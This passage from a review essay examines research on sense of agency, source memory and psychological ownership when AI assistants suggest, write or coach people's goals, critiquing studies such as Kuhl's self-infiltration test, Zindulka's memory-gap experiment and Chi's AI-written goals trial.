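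At the end, the students rated how much they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer. Binding did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Among the 41 students in this analysis, the estimated delay averaged about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the computer.

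Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding mainly reflects how predictably a movement leads to its result. The students felt their arm move, felt the button give way and then heard a tone, no matter who had started the movement. Woolford and Suzuki also cite an experiment in which people sat still and watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. These people still perceived the press and the tone as closer together than they were.

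Binding did track ratings in one comparison. When two students shared the cursor, those who felt they were pressing intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not (*d* = 0.82), and they also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki think binding was stronger because leaders could predict the joint movement better, but the result also fits the older view that binding reflects the feeling of agency.

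The similar averages also call for some caution, because students overestimated the short delays and underestimated the long ones more when they shared control than when they acted alone, and these errors partly cancel out in the average. A study of 41 people could also easily miss an effect as small as the one Le and colleagues reported.

### Can binding test for autonomy?

A computer partner weakened binding in Coyle's mouse experiment, strengthened it in the experiments with Bobby, and made no clear difference when it moved students' hands. Each result has a plausible explanation, but researchers would need to know which explanation applies before they could interpret a change in binding after someone uses an AI. Stronger binding might mean that the person felt freer, or only that the software had become more predictable.

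*Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy* (Antusch, Custers and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. In three experiments with the clock procedure, participants had full, partial or no say over which action to take and when. They showed moderate to strong binding throughout, with no evidence that autonomy affected it.

Other studies, however, suggest that binding is sensitive to more than the mechanics of movement. Le and colleagues cite research in which people with more options to choose from had a stronger sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people showed weaker binding for their own actions when they believed that someone else had caused the result. But a test of autonomy has to detect when people lose the ability to choose. Binding does not reliably do this, so normal binding is poor evidence that a person chose what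 she was doing.

Ratings of control were more informative in these experiments, since they fell when a computer made the choice or moved the person's hand. But participants could see or feel what the computer was doing. The nurse would have to judge how much a friendly conversation had influenced her, and that influence is much less obvious.

### From actions to decisions

An AI assistant that suggests a career change can influence the nurse's decision without controlling her movements. Kong (2026) argues in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that research has neglected the decision stage, where this kind of influence occurs. She distinguishes three levels of agency. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something in the world, such as a tone. Action-level agency is the experience of controlling one's own movements. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a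 decision and committing to it, which a person can have without moving, for example when she silently decides to turn down a job.

Kong bases her case partly on the work of philosophers who treat deciding as an action that can come with its own experience of authorship. She also cites an experiment in which participants believed that either their movement or their thought had triggered a sound. They reported similar agency in both cases, which suggests that people can experience agency without moving.

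Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency while leaving outcome-based measures unchanged. She proposes testing this by comparing choices people come up with themselves to choices they adopt after an AI strongly suggests them. The prediction is plausible for heavy-handed suggestions, but Kong is also worried about subtle influence. If an assistant steers the nurse without her noticing, she may be just as sure that the decision was hers, and her rating will stay high. So although a low rating would be informative, a high one could not rule out that the AI had influenced her.

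The definition also combines origination and commitment. When the nurse adopts the assistant's suggestion after a week of thought, the nurse commits to an idea that originated with the assistant. A single rating of decision-level agency would not distinguish the two, so researchers should ask about them separately.

An indirect measure for decisions would help, but none is well established. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that support thinking, and found a lack of objective methods. They propose recording electrical activity in the brain, because 27 people playing a risk-taking card game showed different patterns when they believed an AI was assisting them. But people might pay attention differently when they expect help, so different brain activity does not establish a difference in agency.

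### Losing the choice of what, when or how

*A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, 2023) divides the pursuit of a goal into decisions about what to do, when to act and how to act. In three experiments, another person or an AI could take over any of these decisions. When participants lost any one of them, they reported feeling less agency in the first two experiments and less motivation to pursue goals at work in the third. Whether a person or an AI took over made a negligible difference.

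In *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency*, Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) adapted the task to study restrictions by institutions such as employers. Participants read about everyday situations, such as planning a holiday, and saw a diagram showing who decided what to do, when and how. For each of the eight possible combinations, they rated from 1 to 7 how much freedom of choice they had, how much control they had, how restricted their autonomy was, and how responsible they would feel if they failed.

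The "what" in this research is the goal itself, and losing the choice of goal lowered ratings the most. In the first experiment, the average rating was 1.93 points lower when the institution chose the goal, 1.61 lower when it chose how to pursue it and 1.37 lower when it chose the time. These add up to 4.9 points on a scale that spans six. A second experiment with 95 students produced the same order, although some individuals in the first cared most about the timing.

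In the second experiment, Vernhout and colleagues also told half of the students that once they had achieved the goal, they could enjoy it however they wished. This did little to reduce the effect of the restrictions, which might suggest that attractive framing cannot make up for a lost choice. However, the researchers did not check whether the students had absorbed the message.

These studies are good evidence that people value choosing their own goals, but weaker evidence about what happens in a conversation with an AI. Participants imagined each situation, and a diagram showed them exactly who had decided what. One of the four questions was how far their autonomy was restricted, and they could answer it by looking at the diagram. An assistant that recommends management leaves the final choice with the nurse, so if she filled in the diagram for her own case, she would probably list herself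 as making all three decisions.

### Feeling in control of someone else's goal

The ghost game shows that a high rating of control is little evidence of where a goal came from. Participants who could choose the direction steered towards the points in more than 99% of trials, and they mostly judged that they had caused the ghost to move. But they were deciding only how to pursue a goal that Didion and colleagues had given them, which was to collect as many points as possible. The researchers removed the data of one person who repeatedly steered towards the losing side, because that person did not seem to be following the instructions. A participant who preferred a different goal would have looked the same as one who was not paying attention.

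The nurse could be in a similar position. If she picks her own courses, writes her own application and decides when to tell her supervisor, she has good reason to rate her control highly, and she would be right about those decisions. But her rating would be the same whether she had wanted to be a manager for years or the assistant had suggested it an hour earlier. Conversely, if a woman who has long wanted to run a ward gives a low rating because an AI handles her application, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the AI had imposed the goal on her.

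Measures of control are most useful for studying how a person pursues a goal after she has adopted it. They can show that an assistant has taken over decisions she would rather make herself, and work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this could also reduce her motivation. To find out who chose the goal, researchers need to ask about that choice separately and check the answer against the transcript. They should also keep questions about control separate from questions about psychological ownership.

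## Can people tell which goals were their own idea?

If the nurse says that moving into management was her own idea, she is reporting a memory, and people often misremember where their ideas came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes the main psychological account of why this happens. People work out the source of an idea from what else they remember about it, such as where they were or the effort of thinking it up. When those details fade, they go by how familiar the idea feels and how easily it comes to mind. After the nurse has spent a month planning her move, the idea will feel familiar whoever suggested it.

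Asking people more carefully whether a goal was their own idea would not help much. Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl (2003) point out in *Self-Infiltration vs. Self-Compatibility Checking in Dealing with Unattractive Tasks* that someone who has mistaken another person's goal for her own will sincerely say that it is hers. Researchers can instead use a set of goals whose sources they already know and test whether people remember where each one came from.

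### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Asking the nurse why she chose management may not reveal whether the goal was her own idea. Research on *choice blindness* shows that people can fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, and then defend the substitute. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

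The same group later found choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea and moral opinions. In the 2012 study of moral opinions, a trick questionnaire reversed two of each participant's answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had written minutes earlier.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013. Participants again missed most of the swaps when they only gave their reasons. But when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had made the choice, they detected 80% of the swaps. So people may have better access to their decisions than the original result suggests, if someone helps them recall the decision before they explain it.

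These experiments mostly involved quick choices with little at stake, and some participants may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. The nurse would surely notice if someone replaced her goal of becoming a manager with that of becoming a midwife. Still, the results show that people can fluently and sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, so her good reasons for wanting to be a manager are weak evidence of how she came to want it.

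*Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior* (Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin, 2010) reports a similar error about goals. The researchers used subtle cues to activate a goal, and participants who were unaware of its influence attributed their behaviour to something else. This evidence is weaker because other laboratories have failed to reproduce several well-known effects of such cues.

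### How the self-infiltration test works

In 1994, Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén published a memory test for *self-infiltration*, their term for misremembering an assigned goal or task as one you chose yourself. *Left-Hemispheric Activation and Self-Infiltration* (Baumann, Kuhl and Kazén, 2005) describes the original procedure. Participants imagine that they are secretaries and look through a list of 27 office tasks, such as sharpening pencils and sorting letters. They choose nine to do later, and the experimenter, playing the boss, assigns them another nine. That leaves nine tasks neither chosen nor assigned. In an unexpected memory test, participants then classify each task as chosen, assigned or remaining.

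Some participants will claim assigned tasks because they have poor memories or are guessing. The remaining tasks show how often this happens, since the boss never asked for them. Researchers therefore subtract one error rate from the other:

self-infiltration = share of assigned tasks claimed as self-chosen − share of remaining tasks claimed as self-chosen

Suppose, using invented figures, that a participant claims 4 of 10 assigned tasks and 1 of 10 remaining tasks. Her score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If she had also claimed 4 of the 10 remaining tasks, her score would be zero. She would still be wrong about many tasks, but nothing would suggest that the boss's instructions had caused the errors.

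Later studies count only the tasks each participant rated as relatively unattractive at the start. People often assume they must have chosen the tasks they like. In one experiment in *Self-Infiltration* (Baumann and Kuhl, 2003), students falsely claimed to have chosen 36% of the attractive tasks and 15% of the unattractive ones. Kuhl's group thinks a false claim to an attractive task may show healthy identification with it. The group reserves the term self-infiltration for tasks that people took on without liking them, which it sees as a hidden form of introjected motivation.

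### Sad students and the boss's tasks

Baumann and Kuhl expected self-infiltration mainly in people who are both sad and *state-oriented*, Kuhl's term for those who find it hard to leave bad feelings behind. One item on his questionnaire asks how people react when told that their work was completely unsatisfactory. A state-oriented person tends to answer "I feel paralyzed", while an *action-oriented* person answers "I don't let it bother me for too long". The theory is that a lingering bad mood makes it hard for people to sense what they like, so they don't notice that they would never have picked an assigned task themselves.

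In Study 1, 63 students rated their own mood before taking the test. In Study 2, 32 people watched either a report about a Romanian orphanage or Mr Bean sketches. The table shows the results for state-oriented participants and unattractive tasks.

| State-oriented participants | Assigned tasks claimed | Remaining tasks claimed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, less sad | 8.4% | 16.7% | −8.3 |
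| Study 1, sadder | 19.2% | 9.0% | +10.2 |
| Study 2, after the comedy | 22.9% | 30.2% | −7.3 |
| Study 2, after the orphanage film | 28.1% | 14.6% | +13.5 |

Both positive differences were statistically significant. Action-oriented participants showed no self-infiltration in either mood. Because Baumann and Kuhl assigned the films at random, Study 2 is some evidence that sadness causes the errors. Participants watched the film after the boss had assigned the tasks and just before the memory test, so the film must have affected how they remembered the tasks or how they answered. The nurse's mood on the day of an interview might also affect whether she claims a goal as her own.

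However, the important groups were tiny, with 13 people in Study 1 and 8 in Study 2. Each person in Study 1 had only six unattractive assigned tasks, so a difference of 10.2 percentage points is about 0.6 of a task. The subtraction also makes it hard to see where the change came from. In Study 2, people who saw the orphanage film claimed only 5 points more of the assigned tasks than those who saw the comedy, but 16 points fewer of the remaining tasks, which served as the baseline. About three quarters of the gap between the two scores came from that baseline. The theory explains why sad people would adopt a boss's demands as their own, but it is less clear why they would make fewer mistakes about tasks that nobody gave them.

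Baumann and Kuhl also have evidence that these errors involve some inner conflict. While reading a text about yoga, state-oriented students in Study 1 found their thoughts drifting to 8.1% of the unattractive assigned tasks and only 1.1% of the remaining ones. But this comparison covers all the assigned tasks, so it does not show that students were preoccupied with the ones they had misremembered.

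### Recommendations from experts

Kazén and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to taking advice from an AI assistant. They asked 60 students to help choose small movements, such as clapping, for a programme to teach young children about their emotions. The students made their own provisional choices and also saw which movements psychologists had supposedly recommended. Later, the 25 state-oriented students said they had chosen 35.3% of the unpleasant movements that only the experts had recommended, compared with 17.3% of those that nobody had picked. The 35 action-oriented students claimed almost equal shares of both groups of movements.

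The experts' recommendations also affected which movements students finally accepted, and this influence did not differ reliably between the two personality groups. Advice can therefore affect people's decisions even when they remember who gave it.

Two further experiments found self-infiltration in state-oriented students who were under pressure or in a sad mood. These results again depended on groups of 11 and 12 people. In the pressure experiment, the overall test for a difference between the pressured students and the control group was not significant. The researchers then analysed the groups separately because they had predicted an effect only under pressure.

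### How well has the finding held up?

Quirin, Kerber and colleagues (2022), in *Not the Master of Your Volitional Mind?*, gave the memory test to 17 male students in a brain scanner. On average, the students claimed as their own 7.8 of the 24 tasks that a simulated boss had imposed and 7.8 of the 24 remaining tasks, so the group showed no self-infiltration. Students with higher scores tended to ruminate more (a correlation of 0.52). When they wrongly claimed imposed tasks, they also tended to have less activity in the right medial prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with thinking about oneself (−0.53). With so few people, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for rumination runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so the link could be close to zero or very strong.

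*Misattribution of duties as free choices* (Jais, Bakaç and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 250 students, a more reassuring sample size. The study again linked self-infiltration to poor self-regulation, and its data fit the idea that people who struggle to recognise their own emotions are more prone to self-infiltration. But Baumann and Quirin co-wrote the paper, and all the experiments described here involved Kuhl or his collaborators. Baumann and Kuhl do mention an unpublished University of Missouri study in which people falsely claimed intrinsic goals more often than extrinsic ones. That result fits the general tendency to claim attractive goals, but the study did not test the effect of sadness or pressure.

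Some of the group's other results are surprising enough to need an outside check. In two experiments by Baumann and colleagues, participants showed self-infiltration after squeezing a soft ball with the right hand but not after squeezing it with the left. The findings about mood and personality need a large replication by researchers with no connection to the group. Even if those findings don't replicate, the test is useful because it compares people's memories with a known record and includes a baseline for ordinary mistakes.

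### A week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember the source of ideas they had produced with an AI. They asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to suggest five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants wrote each idea as a few keywords and later expanded it into a sentence. They did each stage sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, covering all four combinations. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy its text and could edit it only by deleting. The software blocked pasting when they worked alone.

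About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study would test their memory. The table shows the estimated accuracy for each combination.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
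|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst when the AI supplied an idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They scored 37.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they remembered about 60% of these ideas as their own. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had written them up.

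This pattern suggests that people partly inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. The test showed them the sentence but not the original keywords. Someone who remembered nothing about the ideas could credit each one to whoever seemed to have written the sentence. They would do well when the idea and sentence came from the same source and badly when they didn't. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent workflows support memory, but this shortcut would produce a similar pattern even if people's memories were no better in those workflows. The 79.3% in the last row may therefore include many lucky guesses.

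A statistical model that separates memory from guessing gives similar results. The researchers estimate that participants remembered the source of the idea for 39% of the sentences they recognised, and the source of the wording for 62%. When they had forgotten the source of an idea, they guessed that it was their own 57% of the time. The model fits the averages better than it fits the relationships between individual answers, so these percentages are rough.

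Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about an idea's source was 85.2 when they had done everything themselves and 80.0 when they had written up an AI's idea, although their accuracy fell by more than half. When they had written up an AI's idea, they were slightly less confident when they were right about the source than when they were wrong. Asking the nurse how sure she was would therefore probably tell an interviewer very little about whether she was right.

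The experiment has important limits. The ideas had no consequences for participants, and people might remember more about a conversation that changed their career. The researchers also scored answers by whether participants had used the chatbot, so someone who gave it her own hunch and copied its reply would be marked wrong for calling the idea hers. The experiment included no comparison with a human partner, so it does not establish that people confuse their ideas with an AI's more often than with a colleague's. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas in brainstorming sessions.

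Even so, the worst condition resembles a common way of using an assistant. If the assistant suggests management to the nurse and she spends the next month working out the details in her own words, she is doing what participants did when they wrote up an AI's idea.

### Testing memory for an assistant's suggestions

Researchers could adapt Kuhl and Kazén's test to goals that an assistant raises. Before the conversation, they would ask the nurse to list every goal she was considering, including any she had never mentioned to anyone. They would then write new goals that might suit someone in her position, mix them with a larger number of fillers, and have her rate how attractive each one is. During the conversation, the assistant would raise a random half of the new goals, which the researchers would confirm from the transcript.

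Some weeks later, the researchers would show the participant all the goals in a new order and ask which ones she had thought of herself, which the assistant had suggested and which were neither. Her score would be the share of the assistant's suggestions that she claimed as her own minus the share of the unused goals that she claimed. Random selection matters because a good assistant suggests goals that suit people, and people tend to claim attractive goals anyway. If the unused goals were less appealing, the score would exaggerate the assistant's influence.

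A drawback of the rating stage is that the nurse would already have seen every goal before the conversation. Researchers could ask similar people to do the rating instead, although their tastes might differ from hers. Researchers should also put all the goals in the same neutral wording, because Zindulka and colleagues found that many participants used writing style as a clue. Letting the nurse answer that she and the assistant arrived at a goal together would also help, since this is often true.

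A test like this would work better for groups than for individuals. Most people who talk to an assistant about their future leave with one or two new goals, and a single wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake. A surprise test also works only once, because people who expect it may start keeping notes. In practice, it is safer to keep a record during the work than to question people afterwards. Zindulka recommends keeping such a record in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026).

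The test measures whether people remember where a goal came from, and the nurse could forget that the assistant suggested management and still endorse the goal. People forget where they got many of their firmest convictions, and few would give them up for that reason. Kuhl's group restricts its index to unattractive tasks partly to exclude such cases, but an assistant will mostly suggest goals that people find appealing, so a high score would often not indicate harm. A low score wouldn't show that the nurse endorses the goal, because she might remember who talked her into management and pursue it only out of guilt.

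If a woman wrongly remembers the idea of going into management as her own, researchers can use her mistake to study whether she endorses the goal. They could show her the part of the conversation where the assistant first raised management, then ask her again a few days later whether she wants the job and why. If her reasons don't depend on the idea having been hers, the correction should make little difference to her answers.

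## What happens when an AI writes or coaches a person's goals?

Two experiments from 2026 studied people who had just set their goals and knew what the AI had contributed. In one, a language model wrote people's goals, and they felt less ownership of them and acted on fewer of them than people who wrote their own. In the other, an AI coach talked people through choosing goals, and they reported more progress than people who had no help. These results are compatible, because the AI did a different job in each experiment and the researchers measured different things. Neither experiment covered people who have forgotten that an AI suggested their goal, and they may well feel that the goal is their own.

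### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks argue that people can feel that almost anything is theirs, including immaterial things such as ideas. They trace this feeling to people's desires to affect the world, to have a sense of who they are, and to have a place of their own.

Writing a goal usually involves the three things that build a feeling of ownership: control, self-investment and close knowledge. If the nurse writes her own goals for the year, she decides what to include, spends an evening thinking about them, and knows which alternatives she rejected and why. If an AI gives her the same goals, she has done none of this, so the theory predicts that she will feel less ownership of them, even if they suit her perfectly.

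Researchers first measured psychological ownership in the workplace. On the original scale, described in *Linking Empowering Leadership and Organizational Citizenship Behavior Toward Environment*, employees recall the feeling "THIS IS MY HOUSE!" and then rate statements about their employer. Chi and colleagues adapted four statements for goals. One is "I feel like these are my goals", and another, which is reverse-scored, says it is difficult to think of the goals as "mine". The other two concern personal ownership and personal connection.

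Participants could read some of these statements as factual claims about who wrote the goals. Someone who has just copied out a computer's sentences might deny that they are "my goals" because she didn't write them, whatever she thinks of the goals.

A feeling of ownership also doesn't guarantee effort. In *Psychological ownership and feelings of possession*, Van Dyne and Pierce studied employees in three field samples and found that adding feelings of ownership to other work attitudes did not improve predictions of job performance.

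### Ownership of AI-written text

Researchers studied people's sense of ownership over stories, essays and postcards written with AI before anyone tested it for goals. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies in which people did not consider themselves the owners of AI-written text, but did not publicly name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

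Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, analysed the ratings of 31 people who each produced short stories in four ways. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense of ownership averaged 6.29 when they wrote without AI, 1.80 when a model wrote the story from their three-word prompt, and 3.90 when their prompt was 50 to 100 words. Even when the prompt was about as long as the story, ownership averaged only 4.57.

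An obvious remedy is to make people do more of the work. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six chatbots with deliberate *friction*, meaning constraints that make them less convenient. The 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of these chatbots, with an ordinary chatbot, and alone, then rated their ownership of each paragraph from 1 to 5.

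Ownership averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 when participants wrote alone. All six kinds of friction raised ownership. A chatbot that only asked questions came closest to writing alone, at 4.25. Another chatbot, which made participants hold down four keys at once to read its answers, raised ownership by about a point even though it did nothing to draw out their ideas. Participants couldn't copy the text while holding the keys, so they had to reconstruct it or write their own.

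Because of the extra work, participants took longer on average with each of the six chatbots than without any AI, and one padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to meet a minimum length.

Chen and Gero also asked participants what ownership meant to them. Seventeen mentioned their share of the work, and fourteen mentioned whether the ideas were theirs. A single rating can't distinguish these meanings, which sometimes diverge. One chatbot, which made participants draft their own answer before it replied, raised ownership ratings by only about a point. But when asked in interviews which kind of friction had given them the greatest sense of ownership, participants named this one second most often.

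These were short writing exercises, so the results may not apply to goals. A chatbot that only asks questions could still lead the nurse towards management, and she might feel that the idea was hers because she wrote every word.

### Goals written by a model

Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults in early 2026, excluding anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. Each participant wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. The other group received three SMART goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word. Each goal was 30 to 50 words long.

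The table shows the average results from this session. A positive *d* means the average was higher among people who wrote their own goals.

| Measure | Wrote their own | Received AI-written goals | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality, scored by another AI model (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
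| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity to the participant (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

All these differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals also found the AI's goals much better formed, so the difference in quality was not just the result of a model's bias toward model-written prose. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people would be at least as confident about achieving the better-formed goals, but people were less confident.

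Two weeks later, 332 participants returned, with similar return rates in the two groups. When asked to write down their goals from memory, those who had written their own were more accurate, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. Participants then saw their goals again and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% reported acting on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the AI's goals.

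Ownership of the AI's goals barely changed in that time, averaging 4.23 among those who returned. Chi and colleagues conclude that people had mostly not internalized these goals within two weeks.

The loss of ownership was larger for people with low *self-efficacy*, meaning little general confidence that they can do what they set out to do. The published coefficients imply that receiving AI-written goals lowered ownership by about 2.5 points among people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy, and by about 1.6 points among those one standard deviation above. This worries Chi and colleagues because they expect less confident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help. That expectation is plausible, but they base it on earlier research and did not test it.

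### What else could explain the gap?

People who received the AI's goals could not edit or reject them. Chi and colleagues argue that having participants retype the goals made the test conservative, since they put at least some effort into them. But copying the goals word for word may also have emphasized how little say participants had. Most people who use an assistant can ask for changes or ignore its suggestions, so the experiment tested an extreme case.

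The two groups also ended up with different goals. Participants had written about the past year, and nobody had asked them what they wanted next. The model had to infer their goals from a passage that could be as short as 100 words, and its instructions required three clearly different goals. A nurse who had described a tiring year on the ward might have received one goal about sleep, one about friends and one about training, when all she wanted was to finish her wound-care course. People who wrote their own goals could choose three they already cared about or had started on, and they might have acted on these even without the experiment.

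The "importance" item supports this explanation. People rated whether the goal "reflects what I truly want", which measures fit more than importance. They rated the AI's goals lower, so the model may have chosen goals that suited them less well. If so, poor fit could account for some of the drop in commitment and action, and an AI that knew the person better might cause a smaller drop.

The action measure is weak because participants reported their own actions, and one small step counted as much as two weeks of steady work. But they had to describe what they had done, which makes careless answers less likely. The experiment also had no group that received goals from a human stranger, so it does not establish that the AI was the problem.

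These results are somewhat reassuring about AI influence, because participants did not mistake the model's goals for their own. They rated their authorship of the goals at 36 out of 100 on average, and they dropped many of them. Chi and colleagues describe this as a loss of motivation, but someone who neglects a goal that doesn't suit her may be using good judgement.

### How mediation analysis works

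Chi and colleagues argue that people were less committed to the AI's goals because they felt less ownership of them. Their evidence comes from *mediation analysis*, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In its simplest form:

total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and *b* is the difference in the outcome associated with one extra point on the mediator among people who received the same treatment. The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect.

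In this experiment, receiving AI-written goals lowered ownership by 2.03 points. Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with roughly 0.63 points more commitment. The indirect effect through ownership is therefore about −2.03 × 0.63 = −1.3 points, which is most of the 1.52-point gap in commitment. To judge the precision of this estimate, researchers usually recalculate the product in thousands of random resamples of their data. They call the effect significant if the middle 95% of the results exclude zero.

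Chi and colleagues randomized who wrote the goals, so *a* is a fair estimate of a causal effect. They did not randomize how much ownership people felt, so anything that affects both ownership and commitment can distort *b*.

For example, suppose that ownership has no effect on commitment, and that half of the AI's goals are a poor match for the person. People with a poor match rate their ownership 2 and their commitment 3, while everyone else, including those who write their own goals, rates both 6. Within the AI group, each extra point of ownership then goes with 0.75 points more commitment. Average ownership is 2 points lower in the AI group, so the indirect effect is −2 × 0.75 = −1.5. The analysis would therefore attribute the whole difference in commitment to ownership, even though ownership had no effect. In this invented example, the AI group averages 4 for ownership and 4.5 for commitment,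 close to the real averages of 4.19 and 4.53.

Overlapping questions create a similar problem. Chi and colleagues report that ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the effects on participants' ratings of their goals. (A share above 100% means the estimated direct effect runs in the opposite direction.) But someone who feels that a goal is "mine" will probably agree that it reflects what she truly wants, so the questions about ownership and the goal ratings partly measure the same thing.

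The researchers found that SMART quality did not explain the differences in commitment, importance or confidence. But almost all of the AI's goals scored close to 4.69 (standard deviation 0.14), and scores that vary so little can't show much about whether better-formed goals are more motivating.

Their analysis of action avoids the overlap, because participants rated ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Ownership accounted for an estimated 32% of the effect on action, but the confidence interval for this indirect effect barely excludes zero (0.02 to 0.81 on the scale of the statistical model). Chi and colleagues call the causal direction unambiguous. Actions cannot have caused earlier feelings of ownership, but wanting a goal all along could have caused both. A stronger test would randomize something that changes ownership without changing the content of the goals.

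### An AI career coach

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, studied an AI that helped people choose their own goals. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the next month. One group talked to "Leon", a coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Leon asked about their background, their priorities and what energized them, then helped them formulate goals. The conversations averaged 22 minutes.

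A second group answered written questions on similar topics, including whether each goal was something they wanted to do or felt they should do. This questionnaire was an active control, since it prompted similar reflection without a conversation. The third group typed in their goals without any support.

| | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
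| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Self-concordance at the start (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks (1–7) | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |

People who used the coach reported more progress than people with no support (*d* = 0.33), but not reliably more than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.08). The questionnaire group's advantage over no support was not significant. Much of the coach's benefit may therefore come from spending twenty minutes thinking about one's priorities, which doesn't require an AI.

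Self-concordance did not differ reliably between the groups at the start or two weeks later. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné suggest this is because everyone had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement. They report only the combined score, so stronger conviction and stronger guilt could also have cancelled each other out.

The coach made people feel more accountable. Right after setting their goals, participants rated, among other things, whether they would be "held accountable for achieving my goal by the goal-setting system". The coach group scored higher than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.43) and the group with no support (*d* = 0.68). After two weeks, the coach group's score had fallen by 0.63 points and no longer differed reliably from the questionnaire group's.

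Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné used mediation analysis to test whether accountability explained the coach's benefits. Compared with the questionnaire, the coach raised felt accountability by 0.509 points, and each additional point of accountability was associated with 0.290 points more progress. The product of these two numbers, 0.148, is the indirect effect, and its confidence interval excluded zero.

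But the total difference in progress between these two groups was only 0.113 points and was not significant, so the researchers were explaining a benefit that their experiment did not reliably detect. They did find a reliable benefit when they compared the coach with no support, but accountability was not a significant mediator of it. Almost all of that effect (0.39 of 0.43 points) remained after they adjusted for accountability and self-concordance. The paper's title overstates the evidence for accountability.

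The problem with *b* applies here too. People who take their goals seriously may feel more accountable and make more progress without one causing the other. When participants described in their own words how the system had helped, 13% of the coach group and 14% of the group with no support mentioned accountability.

### Who dropped out?

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné randomized 517 people but analysed only 323. Of the others, 84 did not finish the first session, 93 did not return for the second, and 17 failed attention checks. Excluding people after randomization can undermine an experiment, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

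Dropout between the two sessions was similar in all three groups, but dropout during the first session was not. The questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on the task, and 53 of the 84 people who did not finish came from that group. If its later dropout matched the average, it started with about 200 people and lost roughly a quarter of them before they answered any questions about their goals. People who completed 20 minutes of compulsory writing were probably more persistent than average, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was and could hide an advantage of the coach.

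Of the 105 people analysed in the group that received no support, 24 had no written goals on record, compared with 7 in the questionnaire group and none in the coach group. People without written goals still rated their progress, although it is unclear what they were rating. Part of the coach's advantage over no support might come simply from making sure that everyone wrote goals down.

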